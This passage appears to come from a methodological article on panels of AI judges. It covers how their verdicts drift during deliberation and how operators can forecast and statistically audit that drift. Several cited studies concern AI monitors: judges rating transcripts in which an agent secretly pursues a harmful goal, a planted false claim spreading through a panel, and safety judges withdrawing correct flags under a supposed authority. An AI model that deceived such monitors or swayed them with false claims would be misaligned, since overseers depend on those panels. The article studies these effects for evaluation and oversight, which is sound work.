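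Assigned roles can also outweigh the pull toward the model's default score. In the essay-marking experiment, the strict and lenient judges settled well below the score that the same model gave with neutral instructions.

### The better argument or the more stubborn judge?

In the film *12 Angry Men* (1957), one juror believes that the prosecution hasn't proved its case and gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. *12 Angry AI Agents* recreated the trial with twelve copies of either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout, each playing one of the jurors. In each of the 18 runs, the jurors voted after every twelve turns of discussion until they were unanimous or three votes in a row had produced no changes.

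Seventeen of the juries hung and one acquitted. In twelve of the runs, the instructions assigned the film's opening split of eleven to one for conviction. All twelve juries hung because neither the lone juror nor the majority persuaded everyone else.

| Condition | Average vote changes, GPT-4o | Average vote changes, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Votes assigned at the start | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
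| Votes assigned, with an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The jurors in all 18 runs of *12 Angry AI Agents* discussed most of the evidence, but citing more of it didn't lead to more vote changes. The paper attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in many other ways, and there were only three runs in each condition. The jurors' instructions also described their biases and the arguments they should make, so an agent told to play a prejudiced man may refuse to change its vote because it is following those instructions.

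A larger experiment without such characters gives a better test. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now superseded, to judge 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Both models in a pair judged each story separately. If they disagreed, they exchanged explanations and judged it again, for up to four rounds.

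GPT-4.1 revised its verdict on 3.1% of the stories when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini. Claude revised its verdict on 28.2% and 34.1% of the stories in its two pairings, and Gemini on 33.3% and 41.2%. These percentages include the many stories on which the models agreed immediately, so dividing by the number of disagreements shows more clearly how often each model changed its verdict when the two disagreed.

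| Pair | Disagreed at first | Revisions, as a share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 33.9% | GPT-4.1 9%, Claude 83% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT-4.1 1%, Gemini 89% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |

Argument quality could explain this only if GPT-4.1 had the better case in almost all of its 464 disagreements with Gemini. A much simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 tends to keep its verdict whatever the other model argues. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often appealed to values that GPT-4.1 had raised, such as personal autonomy. GPT-4.1's reasons may have caused those changes, or Claude and Gemini may have changed for some other reason and repeated GPT-4.1's reasons as justification.

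#### The direction of the revised verdicts

GPT-4.1's tendency to keep its verdicts affected the direction of drift because it was also the most lenient of the three judges towards the stories' authors. When paired with Gemini, it initially found the author not at fault in 84.9% of the stories, compared with 50.9% for Gemini.

Gemini's share of "not at fault" verdicts rose from 50.9% to at least 66.9% after the discussion. GPT-4.1 changed only six verdicts, so it still found the author not at fault in at least 843 stories. The two models failed to agree on 174 stories. Even if all 174 were among those 843, Gemini must have agreed with GPT-4.1 on the other 669. Some of the rise could have come from stories where Gemini first blamed nobody, which is just as lenient to the author, but such verdicts were too rare to account for all of it. The forum's "not at fault" verdict also blames someone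 else in the story, so the discussion probably led to harsher verdicts on those people.

How readily a model agreed with the other judge could depend on the format of the discussion. When the judges spoke in turn and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed so often that nearly 90% of the discussions ended in one round. When GPT-4.1 went first, about 40% did. When the two answered separately, they agreed at once on 66% of the stories.

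Speaking order also affected the verdicts when all three models deliberated together. The panel found the author not at fault in more than 70% of the stories when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that seeing a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 8.7 and Gemini's by 5.2, but Claude's by only 1.05.

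Asking the models to give some weight to reaching consensus also made GPT-4.1 revise its verdicts about five times as often when deliberating with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini. Sometimes the two models switched to each other's verdicts at the same time.

A minority can also win by introducing information that nobody else has, even if it is false. Wan and colleagues gave one agent a made-up claim about a news story, while the others had accurate but incomplete facts. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs of fully connected GPT-4.1 panels. GPT-4.1 had identified all these claims as false when given the whole article.

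### Do AI panels become more extreme?

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, three of the four agents in each group started on the same side of neutral, which made polarization likely. Yet on a scale from −3 to +3, the agents' average shift was only −0.09 points, which could be chance. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, close to its starting point of 1.5. This looks more like compromise than polarization.

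The researchers then added instructions that might encourage polarization. Telling agents to say what they really thought made them talk two and a half times as much, but their ratings still stayed near the middle. Telling them to be open to unfamiliar arguments raised the average by 0.19 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Only an instruction encouraging conformity had a clear effect, lowering the average by 0.23 points. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* therefore does not support the idea that more discussion makes AI agents more extreme.

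#### Studies that did find polarization

Other researchers have reported polarization, but they often define it differently. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) places each agent's stance $s$ on a scale from −2 to +2 and measures polarization as the average of $|s|$, the distance from neutral. A group in which everyone is at +2 scores 2, and so does a group split evenly between +2 and −2. A rise in this index means that opinions have become stronger, but it doesn't show whether the group has moved towards one side.

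Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, measured how widely opinions varied. Groups of ten agents, all using the same model, were given short personas and a range of starting views, then discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. In a control condition, agents answered the same survey repeatedly without discussion.

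| Model | No discussion | Open discussion | Discussion with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

*Spread of opinions after 20 rounds, measured by standard deviation. All groups started at 0.47.*

In all six models tested, agents' opinions were closer together after open discussion than at the start. GPT-4.1 was the only model whose agents' opinions spread out when the researchers gave them group identities and made them pay more attention to their own side. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this outright polarization. But GPT-4.1's agents had spread out just as much, to 0.60, when they answered the survey alone, so the group labels may only have prevented discussion from bringing them together. A control with the labels but no discussion could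 test this.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5's agents converged during discussion, but they converged just as much without hearing from each other, so they would probably have agreed anyway.

One result resembles group polarization within a faction. When GPT-4.1 agents had personas firmly committed to one side, the average opinion of those in favour of subsidies moved from +0.67 to +0.91, where +1 is the strongest possible support. But this happened in only one model and one of the two camps, and no group in the study polarized from a neutral start.

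Agents with fixed, extreme views can also pull neutral ones towards them. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents using Llama 3.2 moved towards the extreme agents faster and further than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicted. This is closer to the effect of GPT-4.1's stubbornness than to human group polarization, because the agents with fixed views set the direction.

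*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports results closer to the human pattern. In its simulations, groups of similar members drifted away from the neutral point, and adding a language model with neutral instructions pulled them back. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites experiments in which networks of agents polarized, and one in which agents converged because of an imbalance in how they accepted and rejected each other's views. AI groups can therefore polarize, but the evidence is too mixed to assume that a panel of AI judges will.

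### Agreement without a direction

Convergence is much more common than polarization, but it is easy to overstate. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two small Llama agents debated 362 controversial topics. Their final statements had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, where 1 means the software detects no difference in meaning. Texts that take opposing views on the same topic can also score as similar, so this measure may exaggerate the agents' agreement. In a separate test with a larger model, a moderator instructed to build consensus brought even deliberately contrary agents closer together.

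We can't predict which way judges will drift just from knowing that they will agree. If one judge gives an essay 40 and another gives it 60, they could agree on 40, 50 or 60. To predict which, we need to know how far each judge is likely to move. GPT-4.1 and Gemini eventually agreed on 83% of the Reddit stories, but we couldn't have predicted from that figure alone that the verdicts would become more lenient. We also needed to know that GPT-4.1 started out more lenient and, in this format, almost never changed its verdict.

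## Can the direction be forecast before a panel is used?

An operator can forecast the direction reasonably well after a pilot, in which the same judges deliberate on a sample of the cases they will later decide. Without a pilot, the panel's design and the judges' solo verdicts give only a rough idea of the direction, because several influences act at once and may oppose each other.

| Predictor | Expected direction | Support |
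|---|---|---|
| Initial split | Towards the larger faction | Humans and AI |
| Default in the rubric | Towards the default, mainly in close cases | Humans only, with mixed results |
| Assigned roles | Towards the strict judge, when paired with a lenient one | AI only |
| Model's own view | Towards the model's usual answer, if the judges start elsewhere | AI only |
| Response scale | Harsher for sums of money (humans) and two-option verdicts (AI); more lenient for scores (AI) | Humans and AI, on different scales |
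| Shared context | Towards the verdict in the message, often more readily if it is the harsher one | Humans and AI |
| Consensus rule | Further towards the larger faction | AI only |

The table gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't settle a conflict between two rows. For example, if a panel must clear content when in doubt but four of its five judges initially flag a message, the default favours clearing the message while the initial split favours flagging it.

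The initial split has the widest support as a predictor, though it is far from decisive. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model discuss questions about knowledge, values and safety. Among panels that began split two to one and ended unanimous, the first majority's answer won 73–83% of the time, depending on the model. These figures leave out panels that stayed divided. To forecast drift, we would also need to know whether majorities for a harsher answer won more often than majorities for a more lenient one, which the figures don't show.

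The judges' reported confidence may add little to a forecast. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, minority judges who switched had reported an average confidence of 77.8, compared with 80.8 for those who did not switch.

### From a pilot to a forecast

The method comes from research on juries. *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs* (2021) uses a social decision scheme to link individual jurors' opinions with the verdicts of six-person mock juries. If conviction requires a two-thirds majority and each juror independently has a 50% chance of favouring it, only 34% of juries convict.

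An operator can do the same for AI judges in four steps:

1. Collect solo verdicts on a random sample of the cases the panel will decide, and count how often each initial split occurs.
2. Let the panel deliberate on a pilot set, and record how often each split ends in each verdict, including deadlock.
3. Multiply each split's share of the expected cases by the rate at which it ends in a flag, and add up the results.
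4. Test the forecast on cases that played no part in the pilot.

The test needs a baseline forecast, and the obvious one is that deliberation changes nothing. Under that baseline, the panel would flag as often as a majority vote on the solo verdicts, and the average judge would flag as often as before deliberating, as in the neutral model of Choi and colleagues. If the pilot-based forecast is no more accurate than this baseline, the operator has learned nothing useful from the pilot.

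Suppose three judges first decide independently whether to flag each message. In the pilot, a judge who alone votes to flag a message wins over the other two 30% of the time, and a judge who alone votes to pass it wins them over 10% of the time. Unanimous panels keep their verdict.

| Judges who flag at first | Share of cases if each flags 40% | Share of cases if each flags 80% | Chance that the panel flags after deliberation |
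|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 9.6% | 30% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 38.4% | 90% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 51.2% | 100% |

If three judges each independently flag 40% of messages, a majority vote flags 35.2%. Suppose deliberation then changes the verdict to a flag in 30% of the cases where only one judge flagged, and to a pass in 10% of the cases where only one judge passed. The panel now flags 45.3% of messages, about 10 points more than the majority vote did before deliberation.

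If each judge alone flags 80% of messages, a majority vote flags 89.6% and the deliberating panel flags 88.6%. The drift is now much smaller and toward passing, although a lone flagger is still three times as likely as a lone passer to persuade the other judges. Lone passers are now four times as common as lone flaggers, so they change more verdicts overall. With these persuasion rates, the drift reverses direction once each judge alone flags more than 75% of messages.

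The size of the pilot limits which of these forecasts an operator can trust. With 100 pilot cases for each of the two divided splits, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4 points in the first example and 2.4 in the second. An operator can therefore forecast harsh drift of 10 points, but can't tell whether a change of 1 point will be harsh or lenient. Larger panels need more pilot cases because they have more possible splits. A panel of seven can divide in six ways, and the seven judges in Shu's study began divided on 75% of the pieces of code.

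The third step also assumes that a two-to-one split leads to the same outcomes whatever the case is about. Kerr and MacCoun gave a reason to doubt this for juries, since an even split in a case with strong evidence may not resemble one in a close case. If the pilot is large enough, an operator should calculate separate rates for different kinds of content.

### Why average flag rates aren't enough

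The first step can be skipped, and the splits calculated from each judge's flag rate as in the example, only if the judges' verdicts are independent. Hu and Qu checked for independence in their six-judge safety panels. They used each judge's false-alarm rate to calculate how often at least four of the six would wrongly flag the same item if their errors were independent, then compared the result with the panels' actual votes.

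With silent peers, the calculation gave a false-alarm rate of 43.9%, and the observed rate was 43.0%. For the solo verdicts, it gave 8.6%, but the observed rate was 21.6%. The judges tended to err on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.33 between their solo errors. A harmless question such as "How can I kill a Python process?" might mislead several judges at once because they all react to the word "kill".

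The close match with silent peers doesn't prove that the judges had become independent. Correlation makes very high and very low counts more common, so it matters most when a majority requires an unusually high count. That was less the case with silent peers, when an average item received 3.4 false alarms from the six judges, close to the four needed for a majority, compared with 2.2 when they judged alone. The match is also looser in individual datasets, with errors of up to 7.2 points.

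Hu and Qu measured each judge's false-alarm rate after it had read the peers' message, then calculated the panel's vote under that same message. Their calculation shows how changed verdicts combine, but it can't be used to predict from solo verdicts how a message will change them. When the peers said "unsafe", the share of harmless items the panel flagged rose by 78 points from 21.6%.

Shared difficulty affects the forecast drift as well as the majority vote. Suppose the three judges still flag 40% of messages on average, but each flags 10% of the half that look innocent and 70% of the half that look suspicious. Their verdicts then have a correlation of about 0.38. A majority vote now flags 40.6% of messages and deliberation flags 44.7%, so the same persuasion rates produce a drift of 4 points, compared with 10 if the verdicts were independent. The drift is smaller because the judges agree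 more often at the start, which halves the share of cases with a lone flagger. Counting the actual splits avoids the mistake of assuming independence, which can also arise with a panel of different models.

### How accurate are forecasts of AI discussions?

Most available tests predict whether a group's answer will become wrong or how its opinions will change, not whether a panel will become harsher. They still give some idea of how predictable AI discussions are.

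Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, studied 6,925 debates on multiple-choice questions, each between three copies of one model. They tried to predict which debates would turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Predictions based only on information from before the debate scored 0.669 on held-out data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding what happened in the first round raised the score considerably, to 0.768.

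How often a model changes its answers poorly predicts the direction in which they change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama's panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Claude's lost 2.2%. Li and colleagues also tested each model before the debates by challenging its answers with arguments of different strengths, sometimes attributed to two other agents. Model families that changed more answers in this test tended to lose more correct majorities in the debates, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across seven families. Ranking the families by how often their initial majority was right predicted these losses nearly as well.

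They then tried to use the risk scores to decide when to keep the initial verdict because debate seemed likely to make it worse. When they tuned this rule on some models and tested it on another, it never triggered. Ignoring every debate would have prevented 251 harmful changes but lost 804 helpful ones, so even a rule based on fairly accurate warnings could block more helpful changes than harmful ones.

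#### Fitting equations to opinions

Other researchers borrow equations from the study of human opinion change. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. They placed each opinion $z$ on a scale from −1 to +1. One of their equations, in simplified form, is

$$z_{t+1} = \lambda_n \bar z_t + \lambda_s z_t + \lambda_0 z_0 + \lambda_b b$$

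Here $z_t$ is an agent's current opinion, $z_0$ its starting opinion, $\bar z_t$ the average opinion of the agents it hears from, and $b$ a position the model tends towards on that topic. The four weights add up to 1. Adding the last term reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion on held-out discussions by up to 88%, but slightly increased it in one of the nine combinations of model and topic.

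A model's preferred position can influence its opinion far more than the other agents do. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted weight on other agents' opinions was only 0.004, while the weight on the model's preferred position, +0.85, was 0.289. According to the fitted equation, a group that began at −1 would end at about +0.6. For several combinations of model and topic, an equation that left out the other agents made the best predictions on at least one measure.

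This supports using the model's own view as a predictor, but only for agents with assigned starting opinions. The preferred position could also partly reflect the software that converted the agents' text into numbers, as Probine and colleagues acknowledge.

An equation that fits past discussions well won't necessarily predict new ones. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) fitted a similar equation to three agents diagnosing diseases, giving each agent a hidden position that it kept moving back towards. They then fitted the equation to two discussions of a case and used it to predict the changes in a third discussion of the same case.

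| Model | R² on the discussions used for fitting | R² on held-out discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 |

*An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average change.*

The equation's predictive value was modest for Llama, almost zero for Qwen and negative for gpt-oss, although it had seemed to fit all three reasonably well. Predicting another discussion of the same case is also easier than predicting a discussion of a new case. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports an almost perfect fit for DeepSeek V3 and a much weaker one for Mistral Large. We should therefore be cautious about these results, since they measure fit rather than forecasting accuracy.

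*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports better results, with an R² between 0.77 and 0.97 for most model families. But its equations predict the later rounds of a discussion from the early ones, so an operator would have to start the discussion before getting a forecast. The forecast could then help the operator decide whether to stop it.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* comes closest to testing a forecast for an untried panel. It estimates each model's tendencies from groups of identical copies, then predicts what mixed groups of three will do. The predictions closely matched the results for groups combining GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. However, the agents only had to choose between two letters, so they had no evidence to discuss.

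For identical agents choosing between two options, a simplified version of its equation is

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{c\,m_t + h}{T}\right)$$

For a safety panel, $m$ ranges from −1 when every judge passes an item to +1 when every judge flags it. $c$ is the judges' conformity, $h$ is their own lean towards flagging, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

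Suppose $c$ is 1, $h$ is 0.1 and the panel starts evenly split. After four rounds, about 98% of judges flag the item at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 55% do at a temperature of 2. Both panels drift toward flagging, but only the lower temperature turns a slight lean into near-unanimity.

The study found a similar pattern when six copies of GPT-3.5 compared answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At low temperatures, the copies quickly agreed to favour GPT-3.5's answers, while higher temperatures weakened this bias. A pilot should therefore record the temperature used. Song and colleagues, for example, ran all their judges at temperature 0.

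### When the model, prompt or cases change

A new model generally needs a new pilot, even if it is from the same family as the old one. Among the six Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, the share of correct majorities lost in debate ranged from 5% to 48%.

Newer models may also change their verdicts less often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees discuss 50 political and social questions, using three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Members ended with the option they had first chosen in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. If judges on a safety panel kept their first verdicts as often, their average flag rate could drift by at most about 8 percentage points. These figures probably include many members whose committees agreed from the start, so we can't use them to estimate how often a lone dissenter would give in.

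The tone of the discussion did not predict these changes. Members told to be friendly expressed strong agreement in 71–96% of their replies, compared with 10–19% for members told to be hostile. Yet few members changed their chosen option over the whole debate, so a heated pilot discussion doesn't show that the verdicts are about to change.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as a new model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave an agent a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B adopted their answer on 8% of questions when the prompt showed its own earlier answer, but on 89% when the researchers hid it. A panel's software might make the same change, for example by shortening the discussion history to save money.

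How the prompt describes the other judges also affects whether a model defers to them. Batra et al. described the same colleague as having either a strong or a poor track record. With the strong record, the odds that a model preferred the colleague's answer to its own were 1.8 to 6.7 times as high, depending on the model. Professional status had a smaller effect in all three models.

Even a careful measurement of how judges respond to peer pressure may not predict how they will respond to an authority. In Hu and Qu's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 18% of its flags when six peers said the content was safe, and 76% of its correct flags on harmful items when one supposed senior reviewer said so. The two tests used somewhat different items, but the gap is large enough to make it risky to use a forecast made for a panel of equal judges on a panel with a chief judge.

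A change in the mix of cases is easier to handle. If the judges and prompt stay the same and the new cases resemble some of the pilot cases, the operator can count the splits in a new sample and reuse the pilot's persuasion rates.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues show how much the mix of cases can matter. Their three judges rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was, from 0 to 10, in 50 transcripts. In half of these, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. The harmless transcripts all had average ratings of 2.7 or lower before discussion and 2.8 or lower after it, so discussion had almost nothing to change. On the harmful ones, the ratings the judges agreed on in discussion were more accurate than the average of their first ratings. Since all of these transcripts deserved high ratings, the discussion probably made the judges harsher.

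A pilot of only harmless transcripts would therefore have led to a forecast of almost no drift, and a pilot of only harmful ones would probably have led to a forecast of drift toward harsher ratings. If 1 in 100 real transcripts were harmful, a forecast based on the half-harmful sample would greatly overstate how much discussion raises the average rating.

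## How should a panel be audited for drift?

An audit measures how far deliberation shifts a panel's verdicts, and how much of the shift comes from the judges influencing each other. It compares three verdicts on every item: one from before the judges communicate, one from a re-ask control and one from the real deliberation. If the panel has drifted, further runs can help find the cause.

### Three runs on the same items

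The operator first draws a random sample of the panel's cases and decides how large a drift would matter in practice. The audit then has four steps:

1. Ask each judge for a solo verdict, and save its full reply before any judge sees another's verdict.
2. Starting from the saved verdicts, ask each judge again without telling it anything about the others.
3. Starting from the same saved verdicts, run the deliberation exactly as the panel will run it in use.
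4. Combine the verdicts from each run with the same voting rule, and compare the results item by item.

The re-ask control and the deliberation run in parallel from the same solo verdicts. If the judges deliberated from a fresh set, a chance difference between the two sets could look like drift. Li and colleagues avoided this in a follow-up to their debate experiments by starting every condition from the same saved answers. Their control kept the debate instructions but showed each agent only its own previous answer.

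Keeping the instructions the same matters because the wording of a re-ask affects how many answers change. When Hao and colleagues simply told agents to answer again, 8.8% of answers changed, compared with 16.7% when agents were told to reconsider. A control that urges judges to look for mistakes could therefore make re-asking seem to explain more of the drift than it does.

Running the control twice shows how much verdicts vary by chance. On a set of difficult science questions, Hao and colleagues made three identical calls for each answer, and 22.4% of the pairs of replies disagreed.

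An operator can test whether the judges' arguments matter by adding a run in which judges see each other's verdicts but not their reasons. In Shu's experiment, seeing verdicts alone produced 91.5% of the rise in unanimity that full debate produced. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by only another 4.3 percentage points.

### Keep a record of how the software read each reply

A July 2026 study by Yang and colleagues shows what can go wrong without such a record. They tested how an evaluation changes when its operator upgrades the judge. They compared eight judges, four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, on four datasets with 200 to 1,997 usable examples each. Of 18 comparisons between one judge and the next in its series, only two showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, both between the smallest Qwen3 model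 and the next size up.

Debate produced much larger changes. Yang and colleagues paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. When the smallest Qwen debated a much stronger model, accuracy rose 28.9 to 31.7 percentage points from the first round to the last. Pairs of judges from the same model family, and pairs of strong models, gained 0.5 to 5 points.

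Yang and colleagues do not attribute these gains to deliberation, because their software didn't save the judges' raw replies or record whether it could read them. When it couldn't read a verdict, it entered "A" in the first round and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. A judge whose first reply was unreadable could therefore appear to have changed its verdict once it gave a readable one, and a real change could be missed. Nobody can tell how often either happened without rerunning the experiment.

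A fallback like this can also create drift. Suppose the software can't read a judge's first reply to 60 of 1,000 messages and records all 60 as "safe". If 30 of those replies were actually flags, and the judge later repeats the same verdicts in readable form, its recorded flag rate will rise by 3 percentage points.

The log should therefore contain every raw reply, whether the software could read it, any value the software substituted, and every judge's verdict in every round. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to wording, also records refusals separately from garbled replies, since a refusal may be a response to the content. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting template for AI judges, adds the model's version and the date of access.

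#### Unreadable replies and missing items

Dropping items with unreadable replies can also distort measured drift, because the remaining items may differ from the original set. Shu began with 600 pieces of code and dropped any item for which one of the seven judges gave an unreadable reply. After one round of debate, 323 remained, and after three rounds, 291. Of the items dropped in the first round, 31.1% had begun with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Comparing the solo results for all 600 items with the later results for the remaining items would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points.

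Shu therefore compared only items with readable verdicts in every round. An audit should do the same, but its sample will then have too few close cases, where drift may be largest. One judge contributed to 256 of the 277 items lost in the first round. Without that judge, the six-judge panel had far fewer missing items and much the same result. Repeating the analysis without the least reliable judge is an easy check. An operator can also set a limit in advance on missing or cut-off replies, as Li and colleagues did by allowing at most 2%.

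### Is the shift larger than chance?

Suppose a panel judges 1,000 items before and after deliberation. On 90 of them its verdict changes from pass to flag, and on 50 it changes from flag to pass. The net shift is 40 items, or 4 percentage points, towards flagging.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 860 items whose verdict stayed the same. It asks whether the 140 changes lean further to one side than coin tosses would. If $b$ items change from pass to flag and $c$ change from flag to pass, then

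$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-50)^2}{90+50} = \frac{1600}{140} \approx 11.4$$

If changes in the two directions were equally likely, a test statistic above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one of 11.4 or more would occur less than once in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points. When only a few verdicts change, the operator can use the mid-*p* version of the test, which *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found to perform well.

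With the re-ask control included, the full comparison might look like this:

| Comparison | Pass to flag | Flag to pass | Net shift | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo and deliberated | 90 | 50 | +4.0 points | 11.4 |
| Solo and re-ask | 65 | 40 | +2.5 points | 6.0 |
| Re-ask and deliberated | 70 | 55 | +1.5 points | 1.8 |

*Invented results for 1,000 items.*

In this example, asking again accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points, and the remaining 1.5 could be chance. The operator has good evidence that the deliberating panel is harsher than a panel that votes immediately, but not that the discussion itself made it harsher.

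The changes in each direction are worth reporting even when the net shift is zero. Carro and colleagues had single judges read either a debate or a case made by one AI adviser. Debate helped the judges who started with a true belief and hurt those who started with a false one, so neither effect showed in the average.

For scores, the operator can test each item's average change instead. The operator can also fit the Rasch model used in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, entering each judge once before deliberation and once after. A judge's drift is the difference between its two severity estimates. For sums of money and other open-ended numbers, the rank-based deliberation shift is a safer measure.

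#### Three judges do not triple the sample

The test above uses one panel verdict for each item. If the operator tests the individual judges' verdicts instead, three judges produce 3,000 before-and-after pairs. These pairs are not independent, because the judges read the same items and each other's opinions.

A medical study, *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, faced the same problem when it compared patients' answers to several questions with their relatives'. It used a version of McNemar's test that treats each cluster of answers as one unit:

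$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

Let $n_k$ be the number of judges who assessed item $k$, and let $b_k$ and $c_k$ be the numbers who changed in each direction. If all three judges change together on the same 140 items, the ordinary test counts 270 changes one way and 150 the other, giving a statistic of 34.3. The adjusted test gives 11.4, the same as for the panel verdicts, because the extra judges supplied no new evidence.

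Items can also belong to larger clusters, such as essays by one student or messages from one conversation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked whether a benchmark was large enough to distinguish the two models in each of nine neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard. It was too small for four of the pairs when all questions were treated as independent, and for six after allowing for clustering by subject. An operator can allow for clusters by repeatedly resampling the items, keeping each student's essays or each conversation's messages together, and recalculating the drift each time.

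#### How many items does an audit need?

The answer depends on the smallest drift worth finding and on how often verdicts change. Let $\delta$ be the net shift and $d$ the share of items whose verdict changes in either direction. From Kotawala's general formula, an audit with an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% level needs about

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

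If 14% of verdicts change, the audit needs about 680 items to detect a drift of 4 points, 2,700 for 2 points and 11,000 for 1 point. Detecting the table's 1.5-point difference between re-asking and deliberation would take about 4,300 items. A non-significant result from 400 items therefore does not prove that a panel is stable.

Power calculators designed for two separate samples can give the wrong number of items here. In one of Kotawala's examples, the correct number was 1,028, but applying a common shortcut to the output of three popular formulas and tools gave 515. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, handles paired tests, clusters and sample sizes. It also corrects for multiple tests, which matters if the operator looks for drift separately in every judge and kind of content.

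### Finding the cause

#### Reverse the question

The operator should ask the panel "Is this content unsafe?" in half of the runs and "Is this content safe?" in the other half, and should also swap the order and letters of the answers. If the panel drifts 6 points towards flagging with the first question and 2 points with the second, the average drift is 4 points, and the wording raises or lowers it by 2 points.

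This check can expose judges that tend to answer with a particular word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English, depending on the model. A judge with that tendency could answer "no" to both safety questions, clearing and flagging the same message.

The software must translate the answers correctly before comparing them. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its questions had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

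Their current method also separates the effect of wording from random variation. They give a judge each of two wordings twice. If the judge agrees with itself 95% of the time on identical wording and 88% of the time across the two wordings, rewording has reduced agreement by 7 points. They don't interpret this difference when a judge's agreement on identical wording is below 90%, because a very erratic judge's agreement can't fall much further. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and by far the most when judges rated coherence from 1 to 5.

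#### Swap roles and speaking order

If one model always plays the strict judge, the audit can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the model. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, for example, GPT-4.1 almost never gave way to Gemini. If it had also played the strict judge, an auditor might have mistaken its influence for an effect of strictness. Each model should therefore take each role and each speaking position equally often. Hiding the judges' names, as Shu did, keeps judges from giving extra weight to a familiar model.

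#### Mirror the initial split

The operator can check whether harsher judges have more influence by comparing panels that begin two to one for flagging with panels that begin two to one for passing. In ordinary use, the two groups of panels will have judged different items, which may explain any difference in their outcomes.

The operator can avoid this problem by using the saved solo verdicts. Suppose six judges assess a message alone, and three flag it while three pass it. The operator can form one panel from two flaggers and a passer, and another from two passers and a flagger. If panels adopt the lone flagger's verdict more often than the lone passer's on the same messages, flagging has an advantage. Membership should vary from message to message, because a model that usually flags and rarely changes its verdict could otherwise produce the same result.

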